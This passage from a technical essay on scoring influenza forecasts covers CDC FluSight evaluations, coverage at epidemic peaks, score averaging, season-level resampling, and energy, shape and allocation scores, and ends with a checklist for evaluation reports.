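The late forecast in the invented season is what this reference forecast would give two weeks ahead, because from week 3 on it repeats the observed value from two weeks earlier. For point forecasts the WIS is the absolute error, which is 142 for the flat forecast and 160 for the late one, so the flat forecast has a relative WIS of 0.89, or 0.99 on a logarithmic scale. A model can therefore beat the reference forecast two weeks ahead without predicting a peak. That is harder one week ahead, where the flat forecast has a relative WIS of about 1.5.

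*Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports these results for CDC's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts into one. An interval's coverage is the share of observed values that fall inside it, so a 95% interval should have 95% coverage.

| | 2021–22 | 2022–23 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models that beat the reference forecast, including the ensemble | 6 of 22 | 12 of 17 |
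| Relative WIS of the ensemble | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Coverage of its 95% interval, 1 week ahead | 89% | 86% |
| Coverage of its 95% interval, 4 weeks ahead | 83% | 78% |
| Coverage in the worst week, 1 week ahead | 75% | 29% |
| Coverage in the worst week, 4 weeks ahead | 62% | 15% |

The ensemble's relative WIS was better in the second season, but its intervals covered far fewer of the observed values in the worst weeks. This can happen because the reference forecast also does badly when admissions change fast. In 2022–23, admissions rose steeply from October to a national peak of 26,600 a week in early December. The ensemble's WIS was worst for the week ending 26 November at one week ahead and for the week ending 3 December at four weeks ahead. It was best in May, when there was little influenza. Some of that pattern arises because the WIS grows with the number of admissions, but coverage does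 not depend on scale in this way, and one-week-ahead coverage was also lowest in late November.

A model's rank can change substantially depending on whether its forecasts are scored on the ordinary or the logarithmic scale. In 2022–23 the mechanistic model JHU_IDD-CovidSP came last of 18 on the ordinary scale, with a relative WIS of 1.88. On the logarithmic scale it came sixth, with 0.82, which is better than the reference forecast. The evaluation reports no notable differences between the two scales overall. A few very large errors while admissions were high could explain this model's gap.

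### Why the ensemble misses the turn

Most ensembles forecast too little influenza when admissions are rising steeply and too much when they are falling steeply, according to the evaluation of the first two seasons. This is especially likely when the models disagree about when the peak will come. When they do, CDC's ensemble flattens the peak because it takes the median of their forecasts for each week. From October 2022 to January 2023, only one model, a human-judgement forecast, had 95% intervals that contained more than 80% of the observed values. It did not qualify for the full-season ranking.

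The problem continued in later seasons. According to CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models that season, all but UMass-flusion. But coverage was lowest for the week ending 30 December 2023, the national peak. The ensemble's 50% interval also missed the rise in November and the fall in January. A 50% interval should miss half the time, so these misses alone are weak evidence of a fault.

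The evidence from 2025–26 is stronger because the 95% interval also missed observed admissions. Admissions peaked at more than 40,000 in the week ending 27 December 2025. CDC's *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) reports that both intervals missed the increase in late December and the decrease in mid-January. Over the whole season, the ensemble still ranked seventh of 39 models and was one of 12 that consistently beat the reference forecast in all jurisdictions.

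Forecasts in Germany had a similar weakness in 2024–25. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) describes a project whose forecasts were well calibrated overall, meaning that their intervals contained about the right share of observed values. Around the peak, however, many models predicted curves that were too flat and turned down too early. For hospital admissions with severe respiratory infections, some models predicted a downturn in late January, but admissions did not start to fall until mid-February.

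The way an evaluator averages the weekly scores can hide a bad peak forecast even further. CDC describes its relative WIS for 2023–24 as a comparison of geometric means, which give less weight to one very large error than ordinary means do. Suppose Model A has a WIS of 0.10 in nine quiet weeks and 1.00 at the peak, while Model B has 0.12 in the quiet weeks and 0.50 at the peak:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean |
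| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Model B | 0.16 | 0.14 |

Model B's forecast of the peak was twice as good, but Model A has the better geometric mean. Ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by the average logarithm of the WIS, which Bosse and colleagues showed is not a proper score. CDC may instead have meant the geometric mean of ratios between models' ordinary averages. Evaluators often use that method to deal with missing forecasts, and it would not have this effect.

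The published scores do not show whether forecasts improved after the change of data. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, but they used forecast skill for the ILI seasons and relative WIS on a logarithmic scale for the hospital seasons. They found that CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts in every season. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones in the ILI seasons, but had no consistent lead in the hospital seasons.

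### The peak returns as a target

CDC later brought back the peak week and peak intensity, which it now calls "peak incidence". The peak targets probably existed by 2024–25, because CDC's rules for 2025–26 still define the peak week as the highest week "during the 2024-2025 season", apparently a phrase left over from the year before. These are the 2025–26 targets in CDC's order of priority:

| Target | Format |
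| --- | --- |
| Weekly hospital admissions | quantiles |
| Share of emergency department visits due to influenza | quantiles |
| Rate-trend category | probability of each category |
| Peak week | probability of each week |
| Peak incidence | quantiles |

Peak forecasts are all optional, so there may be far fewer of them than forecasts of weekly admissions. The teams that submit them may also be the ones most confident about the peak. A ranking on peak week would then cover a different set of models from the main ranking, and a team's places in the two rankings would not be comparable.

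CDC asks teams to keep forecasting the peak after they think it has passed, and suggests giving a probability of 1 to the week with the highest count. This avoids missing forecasts, but it makes scores depend heavily on which weeks are evaluated. The 2025–26 schedule had 27 weekly deadlines, from 19 November to 20 May. CDC releases each week's admissions on the following Wednesday, so teams could see the figure for the national peak week from 31 December. Only six of the deadlines came before that date.

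The team from earlier that gives the true peak week a probability of 0.10 until that week's figure appears and 0.95 afterwards would have a skill of 0.58 if all 27 forecasts counted, compared with 0.16 under CDC's national window for 2015–16. For peak incidence, a team can enter the published maximum as every quantile once the peak has passed and get a WIS of zero, provided nobody revises the figure. A geometric mean of these scores would be useless, because a single zero makes the season's average zero however bad the earlier forecasts were.

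A probability of 1 is also risky under the logarithmic score, because a late report can make another week the highest. Revisions were usually small in the first two hospital seasons. In the first, 94% of them changed a jurisdiction's weekly count by fewer than ten admissions, and in the second, 83% did. But even ten admissions can change which week is the peak in a small state. In CDC's forecasts of 11 February 2026, 28 of the 52 jurisdictions had fewer than 80% of their hospitals reporting for the latest week. CDC encourages teams to allow for uncertainty in the reported values.

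### Trends in place of onset

Onset is not a target. CDC's old onset rule depended on a baseline for the ILI percentage, and its 2025–26 rules have no equivalent for hospital admissions. The closest target is the rate-trend category, which CDC introduced as an experiment in 2022–23. Teams assign a probability to each of five categories ("large increase", "increase", "stable", "decrease" and "large decrease") for admissions one to four weeks after the latest official data.

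CDC defines the change as the admission rate per 100,000 people in the target week minus the rate in the last week with official data. The formula in its rules instead subtracts the rate for the week in which teams submit, which is probably a mistake, since that rate isn't available yet. CDC based the thresholds between categories on changes in past admission data. They are the same for every state but vary with the number of weeks ahead. *A framework for classifying disease trends applied to influenza-associated hospital admissions* describes such thresholds for week-to-week changes and applies them to two seasons. Both seasons had a similar number of stable weeks, but 2022–23 had more large increases and decreases than 2023–24, which fits the poor coverage of the forecasts in 2022–23.

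A change of fewer than ten admissions always counts as stable. If weekly admissions in a state of 600,000 people rise from 4 to 12, they have tripled and the rate has risen by 1.3 per 100,000, but the official trend is stable. This rule keeps chance variation in small states from looking like an epidemic, but it can also hide the first weeks of a real one.

A trend forecast cannot replace a forecast of onset. An increase can be the start of the season, a second wave or a small midwinter rise, and the category does not give the date the season began. A trend forecast can also miss a peak. In the invented season, cases rise from 400 in week 6 to a peak of 600 in week 7, then fall to 420 in week 8, so a correct two-week trend forecast made from the week 6 data would show almost no change.

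The categories do have an advantage when models disagree. Suppose half the models forecast that admissions will keep rising and half forecast that they will fall. The median of their weekly forecasts may be a flat line that no model predicted. The average of their trend forecasts would give a 50% probability of an increase and a 50% probability of a decrease, so a hospital could see that the forecasters expect a change but disagree on its direction.

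### The 2026–27 season

CDC's public forecasts for 2026–27 give weekly values. *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) for 11 November uses 46 forecasts from 36 groups and gives a range of 8,300 to 34,400 admissions for the week ending 28 November. It covers the current week and the next two but does not forecast the peak. CDC's evaluation of 2025–26 also ranks models on weekly admissions, so a high rank is not evidence that a model forecast the peak well.

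In October 2026 CDC also launched a website with local forecasts and trend estimates. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) reports CDC's claim that the site identifies peaks two to three weeks earlier than previous approaches at state level, and up to 1.5 weeks earlier for communities. These figures aren't enough to show that the forecasts are better. If the previous approaches recognised a peak four weeks after it happened, a method that is two weeks faster still recognises it two weeks late. A method can also gain time by treating every small dip as a sign that the peak has passed, so an evaluator should count false peaks as well as the weeks gained.

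### Adding human judgement

McAndrew, Lechmanik and colleagues (2024), in *Chimeric Forecasting*, scored forecasts of the peak itself in the 2023–24 season. They collected 696 human forecasts of the peak week and peak intensity of hospital admissions through Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. The forecasts covered ten states, the most populous in each federal health region. McAndrew and colleagues then compared three approaches:

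- A control model simulated the epidemic using only surveillance data.
- A human forecast combined the individual predictions.
- A "chimeric" model had the same structure as the control but also used the human forecasts as data.

The table compares the last two with the control. The scores are derived from the WIS but use a different scale from CDC's relative WIS. A score of zero means as good as the control, and a negative score means better than the control.

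| | 4 weeks before the peak | At the peak | 4 weeks after the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak intensity, chimeric model | −0.86 | −0.97 | −0.47 |
| Peak intensity, human forecast | −0.94 | −0.85 | 4.26 |
| Peak week, chimeric model | −0.66 | −0.59 | −0.25 |
| Peak week, human forecast | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.91 |

Four weeks before the peak, when hospitals could still prepare, the model and the human forecast beat the control on both features. The differences between them were small enough to be due to chance. The model therefore added little to what people could already forecast about the peak at that stage, but unlike the human forecast, it also produced a forecast for every week.

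From the peak onward, people identified the peak week more accurately than the chimeric model, but four weeks after the peak they were much worse than either model on peak intensity. The control's error may have been small by then, which would make even a modest human error look large by comparison. The chimeric model's score of −0.47 on peak intensity at that point was not significantly different from zero.

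The control was probably easy to beat. McAndrew and colleagues explain that, without the human forecasts, it tended to assume that a very large number of people could still be infected, and so predicted explosive growth. A historical average might have been harder to beat on peak intensity. The human forecasts often put the peak too late and too high, but their 95% intervals contained the true peak week and intensity in most states as early as ten weeks before the peak.

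The chimeric model forecast the peak better than the control, and it also forecast weekly admissions better more than four weeks ahead. Near the peak, however, it was worse than the control at forecasting weekly admissions one to four weeks ahead, the range that CDC's main score covers. The human forecasts had lowered its estimate of how many people could still catch influenza, and it forecast too little growth in states where admissions grew very fast. Which model ranked higher would therefore have depended on whether they were scored on the peak itself or on short-term WIS around it.

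McAndrew and colleagues also used a model to extend the human forecasts to the other 40 states. Forecasts of the peak week were about as accurate there as in the original ten, but forecasts of peak intensity were significantly worse. This may be because neighbouring states tend to peak at similar times but at different intensities. All of these results come from one winter.

### CDC's check of its season outlook

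Each August, before the weekly forecasts start, CDC can only describe the coming season in broad terms. In August 2025 it expected the combined peak of hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus) to be within 20% of the previous season's. CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares this outlook with what happened, in weekly admissions per 100,000 people:

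| | Peak in 2024–25 | Peak in 2025–26 | Change | What CDC expected in August |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three combined | 19.5 | 16.6 | −15% | within 20% |
| COVID-19 | 4.2 | 2.0 | −52% | within 20%, or higher |
| RSV | 3.9 | 3.0 | −23% | within 20% |

The observed peak fell within the combined forecast's range, but that range was wide, from 15.6 to 23.4. The forecast was also close to a simple reference forecast that next season will be like the last one, so a single success is not much evidence of skill. It did not predict when the peak would occur, so its timing could not be scored, although the combined peak came four weeks earlier than the year before.

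CDC accepts that it was wrong about COVID-19. It describes the RSV peak as "approximately 20%" lower and counts it as consistent with the outlook. But the published rates give a fall of 23%, and rounding cannot bring that below 20%, so the RSV peak was just outside the stated tolerance.

For influenza, CDC forecast a moderate season and later classified it as moderate. Admissions peaked at 13.3 per 100,000 in the week ending 27 December, but CDC's evaluation gives no numerical forecast to compare with that peak. In Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update January 2026* (2026), dated 8 January, forecasters expected a peak of 10.7, about 20% below the final figure, even though the peak week had ended 12 days earlier. They may have used early figures that were later revised upward.

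The median forecast from CDC's COVID-19 simulations put the peak at 10 January, about a week after the actual peak, but overestimated its height. CDC suggests several possible reasons, including immunity from a large summer wave and the absence of a new variant that could evade immunity. It also mentions that hospitals may have tested or reported less, in which case part of the error in height would come from the data.

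## Combining the scores and judging whether a ranking is reliable

Each location has one peak a season, so even the comparison of 22 models over seven seasons had only 77 peaks and 68 onsets to score against. Fewer than that are independent, because neighbouring regions often peak together and the national figure combines the regional ones.

Suppose one model's lead over another has a correlation of ρ between any two locations in the same season. Then n locations are worth about this many independent ones:

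n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ between locations is 0.5, 11 locations are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, so seven seasons provide about 13 independent comparisons instead of 77. Adding locations barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two per season in this case. The formula also applies to repeated forecasts of one peak. If ρ between weeks is 0.8, 20 weekly forecasts are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones.

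In *Prediction of infectious disease epidemics via weighted density ensembles*, Ray and Reich (2018) compared nine methods using 2,469 forecasts from each, all made before the onset or peak being predicted. They averaged the scores within each season, which left 165 values per method, one for each combination of three features, 11 locations and five seasons. They warn that the effective sample size is even smaller. A statistical test did not distinguish the best method from the next three.

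Rankings based on weekly scores can also be unreliable. *Evaluating Performance of Near-Term Influenza Forecasters Across Consecutive Seasons* (Nagraj, Williams and Turner, 2023) followed 11 forecasters of hospital admissions through the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons. Several changed rank sharply between seasons, although CDC's ensemble stayed near the top. Another forecaster, who entered only the second season, did well everywhere except Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina and Georgia. Those four states are neighbours, so the poor results there may reflect a single failure.

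### Comparing two models by whole seasons

An evaluator can allow for this dependence by resampling whole seasons:

1. Score both models on the same forecasts and take the difference each time.
2. Draw seasons at random with replacement, as many as the data contain. Keep all the weeks and locations of each drawn season together.
3. Calculate the average difference in the drawn seasons.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the averages is an approximate 95% interval for the difference.

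*LatENSO v1.0* (2026) uses this method for El Niño forecasts, with 10,000 draws from 36 years instead of from seasons. Shorter blocks can be enough for weekly weather forecasts. *S2S-JEPA* (2026) resamples blocks of eight consecutive weekly forecasts, but acknowledges that such blocks don't capture differences between years. Blocks of this length would be too short for influenza peaks, because forecasts of the same peak would fall into different blocks.

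*A stacked ensemble method for forecasting influenza-like illness visit volumes* gives average logarithmic scores by season for one-week-ahead forecasts of emergency department visits. These are weekly forecasts, but the calculation is the same for a seasonal feature. The table compares an empirical Bayes model with ARIMA, a standard time-series model, and with a machine-learning model called a quantile regression forest.

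| Season | Empirical Bayes | ARIMA | Forest | Lead of empirical Bayes over ARIMA | Lead of forest over empirical Bayes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012–13 | −1.13 | −2.10 | −1.10 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 2013–14 | −1.01 | −1.81 | −0.94 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 2014–15 | −1.31 | −1.77 | −1.14 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| 2015–16 | −1.54 | −1.59 | −1.11 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| 2016–17 | −1.11 | −1.66 | −1.21 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
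| 2017–18 | −1.12 | −1.46 | −1.26 | 0.34 | −0.14 |
| 2018–19 | −2.47 | −4.42 | −2.87 | 1.95 | −0.40 |
| Mean | | | | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Empirical Bayes beat ARIMA in all seven seasons, and resampling gives an interval of roughly 0.4 to 1.2 for its lead. The forest beat empirical Bayes in four seasons and lost in three. The interval for the forest's lead is roughly −0.2 to 0.2, so we can't tell from these data which is better.

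Resampling makes the intervals too narrow when there are few seasons. They are about a quarter narrower than t-test intervals with seven seasons, and about half as wide with four. No method can account for a kind of season that the data don't contain.

A simple test calculates how often chance alone would produce such a lead. If two models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any given season. Seven seasons have 2⁷ = 128 possible patterns of winners, and the same model wins every season in only two of them, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/128, or 0.016. With four seasons it is 0.125.

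Lu and Meyer report p-values as low as 0.0001 for differences in peak intensity scores, although their data covered only four national peaks. The test can produce values that small only if it treats the 124 weekly forecasts as separate evidence.

### How large a difference seven seasons can reveal

The forest's lead over empirical Bayes had a standard deviation of 0.26 between seasons. With that much variation, a t-test on seven seasons has an 80% chance of detecting a true average lead of about 0.33, which means the better model gives the observed outcomes about 40% more probability than its rival. Detecting a lead of 0.1, or about 10% more probability, would take more than 50 seasons.

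Many published gaps are smaller than that. In 2017–18, the FluSight Network's combined forecast beat CDC's simple average by only 0.05 in average score. Combined forecasts resemble each other, so the gap between them probably varies less than the forest's lead did, but we can't tell how much less from a single season. *Accuracy of real-time multi-model ensemble forecasts* reports that in the seven seasons before 2017–18, ten models each beat the model with the best overall average in at least one season.

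Comparing many models makes false findings more likely. Nine methods form 36 pairs, for which Ray and Reich give a significance threshold of 0.0014 instead of the usual 0.05. A test that counts which model won each season can't reach that threshold with fewer than 11 seasons. It helps to name one or two comparisons in advance; *LatENSO v1.0* named four.

A test may also show that models differ without showing which is best. In *EpiCastBench*, tests on average ranks clearly rejected the hypothesis that all the models were equally good, but found no significant differences among the leading models.

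*Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) notes that researchers in this field seldom run formal tests. It argues that a plain comparison can still help someone choose a model, provided that the forecasts were made in advance and all the comparisons were reported. This is reasonable because a health department that has to pick one model loses nothing by picking the one with the better average. But it shouldn't assume that the same model will win next year.

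### Averaging scores or ranks

One bad result can determine the ranking when logarithmic scores are averaged over features. In 2014–15, Model E was the best on onset week, but its skill on peak intensity was very low. If the three features counted equally, its overall skill would be at most 0.11, below the 0.14 of Model F, which was not the best on any of them. That order makes sense for a hospital that needs all three forecasts, but not for an official who only needs to know when the season will start.

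The ranked probability score and the WIS limit the effect of a single zero probability, but their units differ between features, and an error in weeks cannot be meaningfully averaged with an error in hospital admissions. An evaluator can convert each to a percentage improvement over a reference forecast, but the choice of reference then affects how much each feature counts.

The overall score also depends on how many forecasts of each kind it includes. Four of the seven targets in the older CDC challenges were weekly values, so a team could raise its overall score without improving any forecast of the onset or peak.

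Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units, and the consensus ranking of Tabataba and colleagues works this way. But besides hiding the size of each lead, it lets weak entrants change the order of the strong ones. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Skill, onset week | Skill, peak week | Skill, peak intensity | Overall skill | Average rank, A and B only | Average rank, all four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
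| A | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.13 | | 2.67 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 | | 3.67 |

When only A and B are compared, A has the better average rank because it is slightly ahead on two features. B has the best average rank once C and D are added, even though the forecasts from A and B have not changed.

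### One number or several tables

Some decisions need a single score. A contest may have only one prize, a health department may have the staff to run only one model, and researchers who combine models need to set a weight for each. In these cases, whoever combines the scores should decide how much each feature counts before seeing any results, and publish that decision.

Most other readers are better served by a table with a column for each feature than by an overall score, which would have hidden how poorly the best weekly forecaster of 2015–16 did on peak week. Such a table can also show how consistent each method is. Ray and Reich compared each method with the median method for every feature, location and season, then looked at its worst result. The worst result for one of their combined forecasts was better than the worst result for any of the three models it combined, even though its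 average was no better than that of the best two. They thought of this test after exploring the results, so the finding needs to be confirmed on new seasons.

### Scoring the whole curve

The energy score replaces separate scores with one for the entire season. It needs a set of simulated curves x₁ to x_M and the observed curve y:

energy score = (1/M) Σ ‖xᵢ − y‖ − (1/(2M²)) Σ Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

Here ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between two curves, the square root of the sum of their squared weekly differences. The first term is the average distance from the simulated curves to the observed one. The second lowers the score when the simulated curves are more spread out, so a forecaster has no reason to hide her uncertainty. Lower scores are better, and the score is strictly proper.

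Unlike weekly scores, the energy score depends on which high values belong to the same curve. Take the three simulated seasons used earlier, which each peak at 600 cases, in week 2, 3 or 4. Now rearrange their values so that one curve has the highest value for every week, another the middle value and another the lowest:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High curve | 300 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 300 |
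| Middle curve | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 100 |
| Low curve | 50 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 50 |

Each week has the same three values as before, so every weekly score is unchanged. But the rearranged forecast assigns a probability of only one-third to a peak of 600. If the season follows the original curve that peaks in week 3, the energy score is 140 for the original forecast and 217 for the rearranged one. If it follows either of the other original curves, the scores are 233 and 344.

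*Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) suggests reading weekly scores together with the energy score. A forecast with good weekly scores but a poor energy score probably gets the relationship between weeks wrong. That matters for onset and duration, which depend on runs of consecutive weeks.

The energy score still penalizes mistimed waves twice. When a forecast is a single curve, the score is its distance from the observed curve, so in the invented 12-week season the flat forecast still scores better than the late one (696 versus 736). The score also doesn't distinguish errors in timing from errors in height.

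Researchers disagree about how well the energy score detects wrong links between weeks. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) cites several studies in which it was too sensitive to errors in the individual values. In the simulations in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), however, only the energy score clearly separated the true model from all the alternatives.

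The main alternative is the variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of weeks, s and t:

variogram score = Σ w(s,t) × (|y(s) − y(t)|^p − average of |x(s) − x(t)|^p)²

The power p is often 0.5, and the weights w(s,t) set how much each pair counts. The variogram score measures how weeks relate to each other but ignores the level of the curve. Adding 200 cases to every week of a forecast doesn't change its score. Turning the forecast curve upside down doesn't change it either, so a forecast of a trough can score as well as a forecast of the peak. *Forecasting Electricity Prices* (2022) recommends the energy score instead, partly because the variogram score is not strictly proper.

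*Evaluating probabilistic forecasts with scoringRules* (2017) describes an R package that computes both scores. A US project that forecasts the proportions of SARS-CoV-2 variants already uses the energy score, according to *Comparison of probabilistic nowcasts and forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant proportions* (2026). Scoring influenza peaks this way would require teams to submit simulated curves for the whole season, which CDC's pilot does not collect.

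### Scoring the shape

Srivastava and colleagues score forecasts of the trend over the next four weeks. They compare the predicted and observed curves with six standard shapes, such as a surge (1, 2, 4, 8), a steady decrease (4, 3, 2, 1) and a flat line. A curve's similarity to each of the five shapes that aren't flat is its correlation with that shape, reduced if the curve is nearly flat. The score, from −1 to 1, measures how well the predicted curve's six similarities match those of the observed curve.

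This penalizes the flat forecast directly, because a flat line gets a negative score when cases are changing fast. It also shows where the late forecast fails. In weeks 4 to 7 of the invented season, as cases climb to the peak, the late forecast has a correlation of 0.97 with the observed values, even though it is far too low. In weeks 7 to 10 the correlation is −0.73, because the forecast is still rising after cases have started to fall.

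Srivastava and colleagues compared the usual ensemble of many models with one that averages the models' shape profiles, using US COVID-19 forecasts. When the trend in cases was changing, the usual ensemble scored −0.03 and the shape ensemble scored 0.42. Averaging the models' numbers apparently lost information about turning points that the individual models contained. However, the test favours the shape ensemble, because that ensemble averages the same quantities that the score compares.

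The score adds a check on whether a forecast predicts a turn. It is almost completely insensitive to the height of the peak, since doubling every value leaves the correlations unchanged, and four weeks is too short to score a peak date months away. So far it applies only to point forecasts, and someone has to decide how small a slope counts as flat.

### Scoring what a forecast is used for

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, start from a decision. An official has K units of something scarce, such as ventilators, to divide among several states. The best division according to a forecast gives every state the same predicted chance of having enough. If state i gets xᵢ units and turns out to need yᵢ, the allocation score is:

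Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K)

The first part is the total unmet need. The second is the shortage that would have occurred even with perfect foresight, so the score counts only the avoidable part. In one of their examples, two states receive 2 and 8 of the 10 available units based on the forecast, but they need 1 and 10. Two units of need go unmet, but one was unavoidable, so the score is 1.

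Gerding and colleagues applied the allocation score to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the Omicron wave, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. For 3 January 2022, the model JHUAPL-Bucky had the second-best WIS of ten models but the third-worst allocation score. CU-select had the best allocation score even though its forecasts were too low, because it estimated the states' relative needs more accurately. Over 13 weeks, the two scores ranked the models in broadly similar order. Only one forecast, an ensemble, did better than dividing the supply among the states in proportion to population.

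The result is in units that an official can understand, unlike any score for peak week or peak intensity. But it depends on the size of the supply. If there is far too little or far more than enough, nearly every forecast scores well. The score covers only one date at a time and ignores the forecast's overall level, so doubling the forecast for every state can leave the score unchanged. An evaluator could apply it to peak intensity if the equipment has to stay in one place all season, but it would still not reward a correct peak week.

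The score is proper if organisers announce it beforehand. Gerding and colleagues calculated it afterwards from submitted quantiles, which they acknowledge is not proper. The score also doesn't suit vaccines, because vaccines change the number of people who fall ill.

Marshall, Parker and Gardner (2024), in *When are predictions useful?*, offer a simpler measure of usefulness. The evaluator sets the largest error that a hospital could handle, for instance the number of beds it could add in two weeks. The score for a point forecast is its error divided by that limit, capped at 1, which means the forecast is useless. For peak intensity, this score would show how often forecasts were good enough to plan with. Marshall and colleagues warn against using it in competitions because it is not a proper score.

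### A checklist for an evaluation report

A reader should be able to find the following in any evaluation of seasonal forecasts:

- the exact rule for each feature, including the baseline, ties and seasons with no onset
- the date of the surveillance data that count as final
- which weeks' forecasts count, and whether the organisers fixed this before the season
- how the score treats missing forecasts and zero probabilities
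- whether the score that determines the ranking is proper
- separate results for onset week, peak week, peak intensity and weekly values, each beside a reference forecast
- results by time before and after the event
- the number of seasons and the result for each one
- an interval for the main differences, from resampling whole seasons, and the number of comparisons made
- the weights behind any overall score, and whether other reasonable weights would change the winner
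- the forecasts themselves, so that others can score them again
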